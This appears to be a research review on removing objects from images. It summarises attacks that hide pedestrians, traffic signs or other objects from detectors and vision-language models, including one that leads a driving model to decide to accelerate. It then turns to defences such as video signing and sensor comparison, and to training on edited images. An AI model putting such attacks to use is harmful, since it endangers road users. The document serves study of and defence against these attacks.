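| Add noise to the picture | The picture, and usually all or part of the model | Yes | Yes, if the noise comes after signing |

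### Erasing pedestrians from video

In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) erased people from footage of an intersection in South Carolina. Their program covers each person with background from an earlier frame, so the patch shows the real road. They assume the attacker has broken into the roadside computer or can alter the video on its way there.

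With the object detector YOLO26, the number of detected people fell by 97.6% at a resolution of 1280×720 and by 91.2% at 1920×1080. The detector found nobody in 94.5% and 89.0% of the attacked frames, respectively. With Faster R-CNN, the figure was 71–75%, partly because that detector often reported people in empty background both before and after the edit.

These success rates exclude frames with no detected people and those where the program had no clean background to copy. The dataset has 191 frames, and the YOLO26 percentages match 154 and 145 successes in 163 of them. If the other 28 all contained people the program couldn't erase, the rate at the lower resolution would be 81%. Hasan and colleagues also appear to have used the same detector to find the people and to check that they were gone. Anyone the detector missed the first time would stay in the frame, so a different detector might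 still find pedestrians in some of the frames counted as successes.

The attack took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame on a data-centre graphics processor. Hasan and colleagues call this near real time because safety messages between vehicles and roadside equipment may take up to 0.1 seconds. But a 30-frame-per-second camera produces a frame every 0.033 seconds, and a roadside computer would probably have a weaker processor. The test frames were also two seconds apart, so the results don't show whether the patches would flicker in continuous video.

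### What forensic tools can detect

Hasan and colleagues gave the original and doctored frames to three publicly available forensic tools. The tools' AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5. Tools trained on this kind of edit might do better.

Commercial AI-image detectors have a similar weakness with inpainted photographs. Diffusion inpainting usually passes the whole picture through an encoder and decoder, which removes some fine detail everywhere. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that detectors rely on this trace rather than on the generated content. Two commercial services classified 91–93% of pictures correctly when the edited ones came straight from the inpainting model, but about 55% after the researchers restored the original pixels outside the mask.

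Restoring those pixels also keeps research edits minimal, and common editing programs offer it as an option. After this step, the two services recognised only 10–12% of the edited pictures, although more than 92% of the pictures they flagged were edited. A "fake" verdict from such a service is therefore still informative, but a "real" verdict is only weak evidence that a picture is unedited. The most robust detector in the study was right 81% of the time overall but only 56% when the edit covered a fifth of the picture or less, as most object removals do.

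### Changing the physical scene

An attacker who alters the scene itself doesn't need access to any computer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested stickers designed to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from cars on sale in the United States. They designed the stickers using public models because carmakers keep theirs secret. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

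One likely reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. A sticker must therefore hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign throughout the approach only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A fake sign has an advantage because the car needs to detect it only once. With an independent 10% chance of detection at each of the 20 moments, it would succeed 88% of the time.

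Likewise, a 94.5% success rate per frame at erasing pedestrians doesn't mean that 94.5% of people could cross the road undetected, because a system that remembers detections needs to detect a person in only one frame. The chance of detection during a crossing is hard to calculate, though, because failed removals probably cluster in successive frames.

Stickers are more effective against classifiers that judge each photograph separately. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a 2026 test with paper strips that covered about 19% of a real speed-limit sign. Four ordinary classifiers identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 attempts, and versions trained to resist attacks did so in 12. The test used only one sign, photographed from four distances, so the improvement may not hold for other signs.

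### Noise that hides an object

*ADVEDM* (2025) describes an attack designed to hide one object from a VLM without affecting its perception of everything else. The attacker needs the model's image and text encoders, which are often public, but not its language model. With changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value, the attack removed the target object from the model's description in 76.8% of cases, averaged over five models. The descriptions kept 66.7% of the other objects. Earlier attacks hid the target about as often but preserved only 11–19% of the other objects.

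Preserving the rest of the scene matters when a model controls a vehicle or a robot. In one driving example, an earlier attack made the model describe a plate of fruit and a cat instead of making a driving decision. The new attack hid only the traffic ahead, and the model's output was that it could safely accelerate. The attack produced the intended wrong decision in 74.5% and 80.8% of cases across two sets of 100 road scenes, and in 68.8% of cases for a robot arm. It also hid objects from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 in 57.7% of cases without access to their encoders, but this required a noise limit twice as high.

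Like the pedestrian attack, *ADVEDM* requires someone to alter the image between the camera and the model. An attacker with that access could erase the truck without knowing anything about the model. Adding noise is less likely to raise suspicion, because a person watching the same video still sees the truck.

Hiding an object from a model can lead it to invent another. Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, attribute this to earlier attacks suppressing the model's representation of a region, which leaves a gap that the language model fills with something plausible. Their method instead makes the region's representation resemble the background. It requires full access to the model. They present it partly as a way to protect privacy, since people can still recognise the object.

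Across three models and two datasets, the method hid the target in 89–98% of pictures and kept 77–86% of the objects in the original descriptions. An earlier method that suppresses attention to the region hid the target in 80–98% of pictures but kept only 42–62% of the objects. Guesmi and Shafique also report that 14–23% of the objects mentioned were invented, compared with 41–58% for the earlier method. However, the shares of objects kept and invented add up to exactly 100% in 23 of their 24 attack results, although the definitions of the two measures don't require this, so the second measure adds little independent evidence. The noise limit was also high, at 0.2, or 51 of 255 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so some of the changes may be visible.

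Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, tested much weaker noise, again with full access to the model. They tried to replace the whole subject of a picture, for example by making Qwen3-VL report a cat instead of a dog. The attack counted as a complete success only if the model named the cat as the main object, confirmed that there was a cat and denied that there was a dog. With noise limited to 4/255, the attack succeeded completely on 38.2% of 469 image pairs. On another 42.4%, the model confirmed the new object but failed at least one of the other two conditions. For video, with a limit of 1/255, or one brightness level, the attack succeeded completely on 35.9% of 128 pairs.

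Zhang and colleagues caution against treating these limits as the amount of noise a deployable attack would need. They computed the noise for the exact pixels the model would receive and didn't test whether it still worked after compression or resizing, or on another model. In video, they altered only the frames the model would sample, so a system that sampled at a different rate could receive unaltered frames.

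### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these experiments erased an object from the live feed of a working traffic or driving system. Hasan and colleagues used recorded video, and the robot arm in the *ADVEDM* experiments acted on pictures that the researchers had altered themselves. Wang and colleagues attacked commercial products, but with stickers. The closest demonstration comes from medicine. Researchers developed a way to add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it, and during a covert penetration test they intercepted and altered scans on an active hospital network.

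Attackers already gain access to cameras. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Compromise More Than 14,500 Dahua Cameras in 35-Day CameraSwarm Campaign* describes a 2026 operation. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* reports that camera hacking has become common in war, where a feed can reveal officials' homes and convoys' movements. An attacker who wanted to erase a person from the video, rather than just watch it, would also have to replace frames quickly enough to keep the system working normally.

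### Signing the video at the camera

In August 2026, the standards body ONVIF announced a near-final standard for signing surveillance video, which it expected to complete by the end of the year. According to ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026), the camera computes a hash for each encoded frame, a short code that changes if the frame's data changes, and signs the hashes for a group of frames with a private key. Any later edit makes signature verification fail, whether it erases a pedestrian or changes pixel values by one level.

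ONVIF's *As Deepfakes Get Easier to Make* (2026) describes signed footage as "unaltered since capture", but the specification guarantees only that nobody has manipulated it since the device transmitted it. An attacker who controlled the camera might be able to alter frames before it signed them, and one who controlled the roadside computer could alter frames after it checked the signatures. Attackers can also remove the signatures, so the protection works only if the system rejects unsigned video.

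Signing is also slow for live warnings, because the signature for a group of frames arrives only after the group ends. One example in the specification uses groups of eight frames, which last 0.27 seconds at 30 frames a second, longer than the 0.1 seconds allowed for safety messages. A warning system would often have to act before it could check the signature, though the check would still reveal the attack soon afterwards.

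### Comparing several sensors

A second sensor can immediately reveal a pedestrian who has been erased from the camera image. If lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, detects someone where the camera shows an empty road, the system can slow the traffic without knowing which sensor is wrong. Hasan and colleagues recommend developing such checks. Lidar would help less with a speed-limit sign, since it can measure the sign's shape but may not be able to read the number.

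Attackers can target the second sensor too, and Hasan and colleagues cite several studies that removed objects from lidar data. Vehicles can also share what they detect, but Wang, Muller and colleagues warn in *From Threat to Trust* that object removal remains a serious threat to such systems, even though earlier defences detect faked objects. Removal may be harder to expose because a missing report can have an innocent explanation, such as a van blocking the vehicle's view of a pedestrian.

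### Erasing something the question does not concern

Comparing sensors exposes an attack only if they cover what the attacker altered. Suppose a model correctly answers that a traffic light is red, but changes its answer to green when someone erases a parked bicycle from the picture. The light is still red in the edited picture, so a person who checks it will find nothing wrong, and a second camera pointed at the light will also show red. Unlike in the erased-pedestrian example, where the model correctly read a falsified picture, the model here is wrong about something the picture shows accurately, so an investigator would probably attribute the error to an ordinary model failure.

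A signature would still expose this edit, because it covers the bicycle as well as the light. The attacker would also need to find an object whose removal had the desired effect. In *Towards Causal VQA*, erasing irrelevant objects turned a right answer into a wrong one on only about 3–7% of items. But an attacker with a copy of the model could try many removals and would need only one to work, as with the swaps in *SwapMix*. No one appears to have demonstrated such an attack on a deployed system.

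The attacker could also remove the real bicycle before the photograph is taken. The photograph would then be genuine, so verifying its signature, looking for signs of editing and comparing it with data from other sensors would not prevent the wrong answer. The model would have to stop depending on the bicycle, which is one aim of training on edited images.

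## Training on edited images

If a model changes its answer about a traffic light when a parked bicycle disappears, a developer can train it on both pictures with the same correct answer, so that the bicycle no longer helps to predict it. If the edit removes something the question asks about, the developer changes the correct answer too. For an original picture I with correct answer a, and an edited copy I′ with correct answer a′, training minimises

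L = −log p(a | I, q) − log p(a′ | I′, q)

where p is the probability the model gives to an answer. For an invariant edit, a′ = a. For a covariant edit that erases one of the objects to be counted, a′ = a − 1.

This loss never compares the model's two outputs directly. Agarwal and colleagues suggested penalizing any difference between them under invariant edits, but left this to future work.

Models trained on edited images usually make fewer mistakes on such images. In the newest studies, though, much of the gain came from getting better at the task in general, not from relying less on misleading cues.

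### Early results with erased objects

Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on ordinary VQA data plus invariant edits in which the erased object did not overlap anything mentioned in the question or answer. The flip rate fell from 17.2% to 16.1% for CNN+LSTM, from 7.5% to 7.1% for SAAA and from 8.1% to 7.7% for SNMN, a relative reduction of only 5–6%. SAAA also lost one point of accuracy. The starting figures come from the models before any fine-tuning, so extra training alone could explain some of this small reduction.

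In a second, better-controlled experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of each model for each of five kinds of question, one on original pictures only and the other on both originals and edits. The copy trained with edits flipped its answers less often in all 15 comparisons, by 2% to 23% in relative terms.

Covariant edits had a much larger effect. The table shows how often the models failed to lower their count by exactly one after an object was erased.

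| Model | Originals only | With covariant edits | With covariant and invariant edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 83.8% | 50.7% | 59.6% |
| SAAA | 77.7% | 45.9% | 52.7% |
| SNMN | 77.1% (73.1% in the appendix) | 44.2% | 51.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary counting questions fell by 0.6 to 1.6 points with covariant edits alone and stayed within half a point with both kinds.

The last column is the safer measure of progress. When the training edits were all covariant, every inpainted picture had one object fewer than its original, so a model could learn to lower its count whenever it detected traces of inpainting. Invariant edits make that shortcut unreliable because they leave the same traces without changing the count. When Agarwal and colleagues added invariant edits, failures rose by 7 to 9 points, which would fit with the models having used the shortcut. But invariant edits also teach a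 model to keep its answer, which could also explain the rise.

### The cost of ignoring context

Gupta and colleagues trained models on swapped features, replacing the features of each irrelevant object in a training picture with a probability of one half. MCAN's context reliance, the share of its correct answers that at least one swap could change, fell from 45.1% to 26.9%. Its ordinary accuracy also fell, from 70.6% to 61.0%.

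| Per 100 questions | Ordinary training | Training with swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Right under every swap | 38.8 | 44.6 |
| Right at first, but changed by a swap | 31.8 | 16.4 |
| Wrong at first | 29.5 | 39.0 |

The number of fragile correct answers fell by about 15 per 100 questions. On balance, about 6 of these became reliably correct and more than 9 became wrong. Most of the reduction in context reliance therefore came from MCAN no longer answering fragile questions correctly.

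Gupta and colleagues explain that MCAN had reached its high accuracy by using correlations in the context. The loss in accuracy was only 2.2 points when the model received true labels instead of a detector's vectors, which suggests that context is most useful when perception is poor. LXMERT's accuracy hardly changed in either condition, but its pretraining had included the test images.

### Unlearning a misleading cue

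The PURGE framework, from *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, trains a model to unlearn spurious associations. For example, boats usually appear with water, so a model may report a boat when shown only water. PURGE uses two sets of pictures: a retain set, on which the model should keep answering "yes", and a forget set, on which it should become less likely to answer "yes".

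There are three ways of building the sets. PURGE-D separates objects from their backgrounds, and PURGE-H erases objects and sorts the pictures by whether the model answered correctly. PURGE-M, which had the best results on most benchmarks, uses only unedited photographs. Its retain set has boats without water and its forget set has water without boats. With the most successful of three loss functions, training minimises

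L = −log p(yes | boat, no water) + (2λ/β) log(1 + [p(yes | water, no boat) / p₀(yes | water, no boat)]^β)

where p₀ is the model's probability before training. The first term rewards the model for recognising boats without help from water. The second shrinks as the model becomes less likely than it originally was to report a boat on empty water. The weight λ was 1 and β, which controls how sharply the penalty changes, was 0.1. Each version trained on about 16,000 examples.

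A controlled test used pictures that lacked an object but kept the surroundings associated with it. The original model reported the missing object in 56–65% of cases, and the trained versions in 12–23%. On inpainted pictures, PURGE-M cut the rate from 64.8% to 22.5%. It had not trained on inpainted pictures, so it could not have learned to treat inpainting as a sign that the object was missing.

A separate breakdown, covering photographs from the same part of COCO as the training data, casts doubt on whether the training weakened the cue. The figures below are for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

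| Photograph contains | "Yes" before PURGE-M | "Yes" after PURGE-M |
|---|---|---|
| Object and cue | 60% | 83% |
| Object only | 52% | 77% |
| Cue only | 68% | 41% |
| Neither | 55% | 30% |

The model became much better at telling whether the object was there. But when the object was absent, the rate of false "yes" answers was higher with the cue than without it, by 13 points before training and 11 points after. The gap stayed at 12 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and went from 11 to 10 for Qwen3.5-9B. The photographs with and without the cue are different, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the cue alone, but they should have narrowed more if the models had come to rely on it much less.

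The 41% is also hard to reconcile with the controlled test, where PURGE-M reported the absent object in only 19.8% of cue-only photographs.

Before this training, LLaVA was unusually weak, answering "yes" slightly more often when the object was absent than when it was present. Moon and colleagues had measured 75–80% accuracy for the older LLaVA-v1.5 on similar questions. A model that starts near chance can improve a lot from practice with the question format. Training another copy on the same questions about randomly chosen photographs would show how much of the improvement came from practice, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

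Results on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects, also point to a general improvement. In its hardest part, the questions about absent objects name things that often accompany the objects in the picture. PURGE-M raised LLaVA's accuracy there from 77.6% to 93.0%. The published figures imply that LLaVA wrongly reported none of the absent objects before training and about 6% of them afterwards. The whole gain came from recognising more of the objects that were present, 92% of them instead of 55%.

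PURGE-M caused few new errors. On 2,400 questions designed to expose spurious cues, 464 of LLaVA's wrong answers became right and 18 of its right answers became wrong. But the benchmarks mostly test for invented objects and misleading cues, so they provide little evidence about other abilities, such as reading text.

### Teaching a model how its answer should change

*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses covariant edits in distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. In the main experiment, the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that also receives a hint about the answer.

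To make a pair of pictures, a language model takes a multiple-choice question about a picture and chooses a wrong answer that one local edit could make correct. An image editor, Qwen-Image-3.0, then makes the edit. Of 5,079 candidate pairs, 2,959 passed the automatic checks, and 594 of these were set aside for testing.

Let S and T be the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, with A for the original picture and B for the edited one. The loss is

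L = D(S_A, T_A) + D(S_B, T_B) + λ D(S_A/S_B, T_A/T_B)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The ratios are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose an edit turns a red mug blue. The teacher's probability for "red" falls from 90% to 20%, but the student's falls only from 80% to 60%. The third term pushes the student to respond to the edit as strongly as the teacher does. A bias towards "red" that multiplies the teacher's odds equally for both pictures cancels out in the ratio, so this term doesn't pass it on to the student.

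The results for Qwen3.5-4B separate the effects of distillation, edited images and the third term. The "failed to update" column shows how often the model got the edited image wrong when it had answered the original correctly.

| Training | Original right | Edited right | Both right | Failed to update | Average on seven ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 79.5% | 47.6% | 23% | 77.3% |
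| Distillation on originals | 74.8% | 80.0% | 60.6% | 19% | 79.8% |
| Both pictures, no third term | 72.7% | 81.3% | 59.1% | 19% | 79.4% |
| Both pictures, full loss | 78.1% | 82.8% | 65.8% | 16% | 81.0% |

The full method raised the share of pairs with both answers right by 18.2 points, but 13 of those points came from distillation on the original images alone. Adding the edited images without the third term slightly lowered the score. The full method's advantage over distillation on the originals was 5.2 points, and it was 6.3 points with a smaller student and 5.9 with a larger, separate teacher, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

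Much of the improvement also came from the original pictures, which the untrained model did worse on than the edited ones. The edited pictures were probably easier because the language model had to choose edits that were easy to see and left only one plausible answer. The rate of failure to update, which is closer to what the method is meant to correct, fell from 23% to 16%.

Ordinary accuracy did not fall, as the last column shows. Sun and colleagues also report that their 4-billion-parameter student beat the far larger DeepSeek-V4.1 by 22.4 points on the paired test. But the student had trained on pairs from the same pipeline as the test, so the result is not a fair comparison of the two models' general ability.

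### Edits based on a model's explanation

Ding and colleagues explored whether edits of the evidence a model cites could also serve as training data. They made 48 driving examples with questions about how many axles a vehicle had. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B was 69.0% accurate on the originals and 34.5% on the edited copies, and its initial training loss was four times as high on the copies. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 48, but both would fit a set of 29 (20 and 10 correct), so the accuracy may describe only some of the examples.

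An example with a high loss will change the model a lot, but a badly edited picture with the wrong label would also have a high loss. In the examples shown, the model's attention appeared to concentrate more on the axles after fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues did not measure whether the model's explanations had become more faithful, and they present the study as preliminary.

### Whether a model could learn to recognise the edit

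Most of these studies tested their models on the same kind of edit that they used for training.

| Training | Edits in training | Edits in the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Adversarial network | Same |
| Gupta and colleagues | Swapped object vectors | Same |
| PURGE-H | LaMa inpainting | Same, plus masked and unedited pictures |
| PURGE-M | None | LaMa inpainting, plus masked and unedited pictures |
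| Sun and colleagues | Qwen-Image-3.0 | Same |

A model trained on edited images could do well on a matching test by learning the marks the editing tool leaves. This is a risk with the data from Sun and colleagues, because their editor returns every picture as a 1024×1024 square, whatever the shape of the original. Every edit also makes a previously wrong option correct, so a model that recognised an edited picture could rule out the answer the scene would normally suggest without examining the altered object closely.

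Sun and colleagues ran a control that makes the simplest version of this shortcut unlikely. They kept the image pairs but asked about something outside the edited region, so the correct answer was the same for both images. The model got both answers right on 59.9% of pairs before training, 66.5% after distillation on original images and 73.6% with the full method. A model that had only learned to change its answer for edited images would have done worse. The control can't rule out that traces of editing help the model find the altered region when the question is about that region.

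Better editing would reduce the risk. The training method in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) keeps the unedited regions of the two pictures aligned pixel by pixel, which avoids differences in size and position. Even when the pictures are aligned, diffusion inpainting changes pixel values outside the mask, so a developer would also have to paste the original pixels back there to remove this trace. Nebioglu and colleagues trained detectors with pictures restored in this way, and the detectors became only slightly better at spotting them. A VQA model would therefore probably struggle to learn the shortcut from such pictures.

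Testing with a different tool would be a more direct check. Wen and colleagues did this in their study of scene descriptions, which involved no training. They erased objects with Nano Banana 2, then remade all the edited pictures with MAT, an older inpainting model of a different type, and the gap between people and models remained. A training study could make its training edits with one tool and its test edits with another. It could also inpaint patches of bare background in some training pictures without changing the answers, so that traces of inpainting would no longer indicate that an object had been removed.

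## What a changed answer shows about the model

A model can change its answer after an edit for at least four reasons. It may have relied on a spurious cue, made sensible use of context, or reacted to traces of the edit, or its answers may vary by chance even when the input stays the same. Developers who train a model on invariant edits treat every changed answer as a fault. Yeh and colleagues assume a spurious cue is the cause when they attribute changed answers to "shallow patterns". Most experiments so far can't rule out all the alternatives, partly because they tested quite different things.

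### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | Removed or changed | Who judged it irrelevant | What counts as failure | Edits per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, invariant | Every object of one class | A word list: neither question nor answer names it | Any change of answer | 2.4 on average; every edit counts |
| Agarwal and colleagues, covariant | One of the objects to be counted | Nobody: the question is about it | A count that doesn't fall by exactly one | 1.6 on average; every edit counts |
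| Gupta and colleagues | One object's vector, swapped for another | GQA's stored reasoning steps | A right answer that changes under any swap | Up to 20 for each irrelevant object |
| Yang and colleagues | All background vectors at once | GQA's stored reasoning steps | A right answer that becomes wrong | 1 |
| Reich and colleagues | The irrelevant vectors, then the relevant ones | GQA's annotations | An answer that changes without the context or survives without the evidence | 2 |
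| Yeh and colleagues | An object class that a person's explanation cites | A word list: neither question nor answer names it | A wrong answer, or an explanation unlike the reference | 1 |
| Moon and colleagues | Every object of one kind | The researchers, for questions about other objects | The same answer about the erased object, or a new answer about another | About 3.5 per photograph; every edit counts |
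| Luo and colleagues | One essential part | Nobody: the question is about it | Any answer except "not visible" | 1 |
| Ding and colleagues | A feature that the model cited | Nobody: the model called it relevant | An answer or explanation that conflicts with the edit | Up to 2, averaged |
| Wen and colleagues | One object at a time | Nobody in advance: people's descriptions reveal its importance | A different most important object from the one people's descriptions indicate | 3–6 per photograph, ranked |

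The four explanations matter most when an answer changes after an invariant edit. In a covariant test, the usual error is an unchanged answer, which chance or a badly filled patch is unlikely to cause. But a remnant of the object, such as a cat's tail, can cause it.

### A spurious cue

In one example from Agarwal and colleagues, glass vases stand on glass shelves and the question is what the shelves are made of. When the program erased the vases, all three models switched from the correct answer to a wrong one. They may have based their original answer on the vases, which were also glass.

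Other flips have no such obvious link. Gupta and colleagues swapped a boot for a snow boot, and MCAN's answer to "Is the sweater blue?" changed from "no" to "yes". Snow boots might have tended to appear with blue sweaters in the training data. Or the model's scores for "yes" and "no" might have been so close that almost any change to the image would have reversed their order.

If a model relies on a spurious cue, removing the same kind of object should shift its answer in the same direction in many photographs, and removing other objects of similar size should not. Adding the object to photographs that lack it should shift the answer the other way. A single changed answer can't establish this pattern, but the invariant test set of Agarwal and colleagues, with 108,239 edited items, is large enough to look for it.

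### Sensible use of context

Another photograph from Agarwal and colleagues shows giraffes and some partly hidden zebras. After the program erased the giraffes, the models no longer detected the zebras. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the models had confused the two animals. But giraffes and zebras live in the same places, so a giraffe is also reasonable evidence that a partly hidden shape is a zebra.

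An invented example shows when such a flip is rational. Suppose a photograph contains a blurred object that, judged by its own pixels, is equally likely to be a computer mouse or a bar of soap. A keyboard lies beside it, which makes "mouse" nine times likelier relative to "soap". By Bayes' rule,

odds of mouse to soap = 1 × 9 = 9, so the probability of a mouse is 9/10, or 90%

A system that answers "mouse" will be right in 90% of such pictures, compared with 50% if it ignores the keyboard. If an editor erases the keyboard, the odds return to even, and the system no longer has a reason to prefer "mouse". If it then picks at random, it will change its answer half the time. The object is still a mouse, so each change counts as an error under the answer key.

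The system may even have good reason to switch to "soap". Suppose a keyboard appears in 45% of pictures of a mouse and 5% of pictures of soap, which gives the same ratio of nine. A keyboard is then missing from 55% of the mouse pictures and 95% of the soap pictures. If the system doesn't know that the keyboard was edited out, the keyboard's absence lowers the probability of a mouse to 55/(55 + 95), or 37%.

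Suppose instead that the object is sharp and its own pixels favour "mouse" by 99 to 1. The keyboard raises the odds to 891 to 1, and removing it returns them to about 99 to 1, so the answer should not change. A model that uses context sensibly should therefore flip mainly when the object is hard to make out. Flips on clearly visible objects suggest that the model gives context too much weight.

A model may perceive the object much less clearly than a person does, so it may have good reason to use context that a person wouldn't need. The fall in MCAN's context reliance from 45% to 16% with true labels is therefore relevant, although the labels also changed the test.

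Agarwal and colleagues' annotators seldom needed the erased objects, and only 5.7% of the sampled items had a stored answer that at least one annotator called ambiguous. However, the annotators saw the answer before judging it, and someone shown a blurred object and the word "mouse" might well agree without having been able to name the object. Asking people to answer the question themselves, as Luo and colleagues did, is a stricter test.

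### Traces of the edit

Inpainting can change a model's output even when nobody is trying to remove a particular object. In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) masked or degraded the centre of each picture and refilled it with one of three versions of Stable Diffusion. They compared captions of the original and refilled pictures. In one pair of captions, a man in a blue shirt became a woman in a blue shirt. In another, a blue and white plane became "a blue truck with a tail".

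Captions were generally better when the filling was closer to the original. But the correlations are based on few points, because each point combines one of the three versions with one of three ways of degrading the centre.

The subject of a photograph also tends to be in the centre, so the inpainting model often had to repaint part of the man or the plane. If the new face looked like a woman's, the new caption was correct. The study therefore shows that inpainting can change what a picture depicts, but it doesn't show how a model reacts when a patch of bare wall is refilled.

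Yashwante and colleagues also tracked attention in a separate image encoder and found that it shifted more inside the refilled area than outside it at every layer. If VLMs behave similarly, traces of the edit should matter less for questions about objects far from the refilled area. Researchers could test this by comparing flip rates for questions about nearby and distant objects.

### Chance variation between runs

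Many VLMs choose each word at random according to its probability, so the same picture and question can produce different answers. Luo and colleagues asked nine current models the same question twice about the same 452 edited pictures. The two runs disagreed on whether the part was "not visible" for 5.5–22.6% of the pictures, depending on the model.

The table compares these flips with those that occurred after the detector reported the part missing. "Towards" means a change to "not visible", which was the correct answer for every picture.

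| Model | Same question again: towards / away | After the report: towards / away |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 / 17 | 80 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 / 9 | 30 / 10 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 50 / 51 | 72 / 0 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 58 / 41 | 65 / 4 |

GLM 5.3 FlashX changed more answers when asked again (101) than after the report (72), but all 72 changes after the report went in the right direction, while the changes on repetition cancelled out. Counting changes alone would therefore miss the report's effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a net gain of 20 correct answers after the report, not much more than the difference of 13 between its two identical runs. The comparison is not exact, because the request with the report also quoted the model's first answer, which may have reduced random changes.

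The same reasoning applies to edits. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability p each time it receives a certain picture. The chance that two runs on that picture differ is

2p(1 − p)

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question about an image with probability 0.9. A researcher who asks once before an edit and once after it will record a flip 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if the edit has no effect. If the edit lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.7, the flip rate rises to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 34%. More than half of that rate would be present even if the edit had no effect, so researchers need to measure how often the answer flips when they repeat the question on the unedited image before crediting any flips to an edit.

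Subtracting the two rates can still hide an effect. If the model answers "yes" half the time before the edit, the flip rate is 50% whatever the edit does, even if it makes the model answer "yes" every time. Asking several times about each picture and comparing the shares of "yes" answers avoids this problem. Unstable answers can be common. Two independent runs on one picture differ at most half the time on average, so GLM's 22% disagreement implies its answers vary on roughly 45% of the pictures or more.

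The classifiers that Agarwal and colleagues tested always give the answer with the highest score, so repeating the same question about the same image would reveal nothing about them. But when two answers have almost equal scores, a slight change to the pixels can reverse which one is higher. Shifting the picture slightly or changing its brightness is a better check for such models.

### Comparing models with people

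Wen and colleagues compared models with people more thoroughly than the other removal experiments did. They call their measure of an object's importance Counterfactual Semantic Saliency. For the 307 scenes and 1,306 removals, they collected 16,603 usable descriptions from 227 people. They told both people and models to "make your best guess of what might be happening" in one sentence. Each of the 19 models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, described every picture five times.

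The 73% agreement between people comes from splitting the ten or so who described each edited picture into two groups; the figure for the models was 57–65%. For the full ranking of objects, the average correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.58 between the groups and 0.37–0.51 for the models. Both groups appear to have used the same descriptions of the original photographs, while each model used its own, which may have slightly raised the agreement between people.

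The gap depended on how consistently people agreed about a scene.

| Scenes, by how consistently people agreed | Average model matched people | Groups of people matched each other |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 34% | 29% |
| Second quarter | 51% | 65% |
| Third quarter | 74% | 99% |
| Highest quarter | 92% | 100% |

Ambiguous scenes therefore can't explain the gap, which was absent in the lowest quarter and clear in the rest. But Wen and colleagues sorted the scenes using the same people's descriptions, so the near-perfect scores in the top half partly result from that sorting. The models also scored 92% in the highest quarter, so they usually found the object that mattered when people clearly agreed on it.

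The models gave more weight than people did to an object's size, central position and visual contrast. Models that gave the most extra weight to size tended to agree least with people (a correlation of −0.61), and Wen and colleagues call size the dominant cause of the gap. The correlation is suggestive, but it was one of four such tests, and its p-value of 0.021 is above the 0.0125 threshold set by the usual correction.

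A model's disagreement with people isn't always a fault. In one scene, people's descriptions changed most when a fishing rod was removed, and some then described the remaining equipment as trash. The rod was not the most important object for any of the 19 models, and removing a much larger white bird changed their descriptions more. With the rod gone, some models still identified the scene as fishing from the surroundings, which is arguably the better interpretation, but others described the rod as though it were still there.

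When Wen and colleagues remade the edited pictures with a second editor, MAT, the gap remained for all 19 models, and models and people still differed in what they gave weight to. The findings are therefore unlikely to depend on how the first editor, Nano Banana 2, fills the space left by a removed object. However, Wen and colleagues report new descriptions only from the models, so the human benchmark still came from the Nano Banana 2 pictures. Any visible flaws that MAT added would have affected only the models and could have widened the gap.

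Another check measured changes outside the mask. These were only weakly related to the object's size, and only one model differed significantly from people in how these changes related to changes in descriptions.

Neither check accounts for the filled patch, which is roughly as large as the object it replaces. A model that reacted to synthetic texture more than people do would therefore appear more sensitive to the removal of large objects. Inpainting background patches of the same sizes would show whether this contributed.

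### Controls that separate the explanations

Four controls would help to tell the explanations apart. The table shows what each explanation predicts when a removal has caused a flip.

| Cause of the flip | Ask again about the same picture | Inpaint an empty patch of equal area | Erase the object with a second editor | Ask people about the edited picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue | Answer stays | Answer stays | Same flip | They give the original answer |
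| Sensible use of context | Answer stays | Answer stays | Same flip | They often become unsure or change too |
| Traces of the edit | Answer stays | Answer often flips | Result often differs | They usually give the original answer |
| Chance | Flips just as often | Flips just as often | Flips just as often | They give the original answer |

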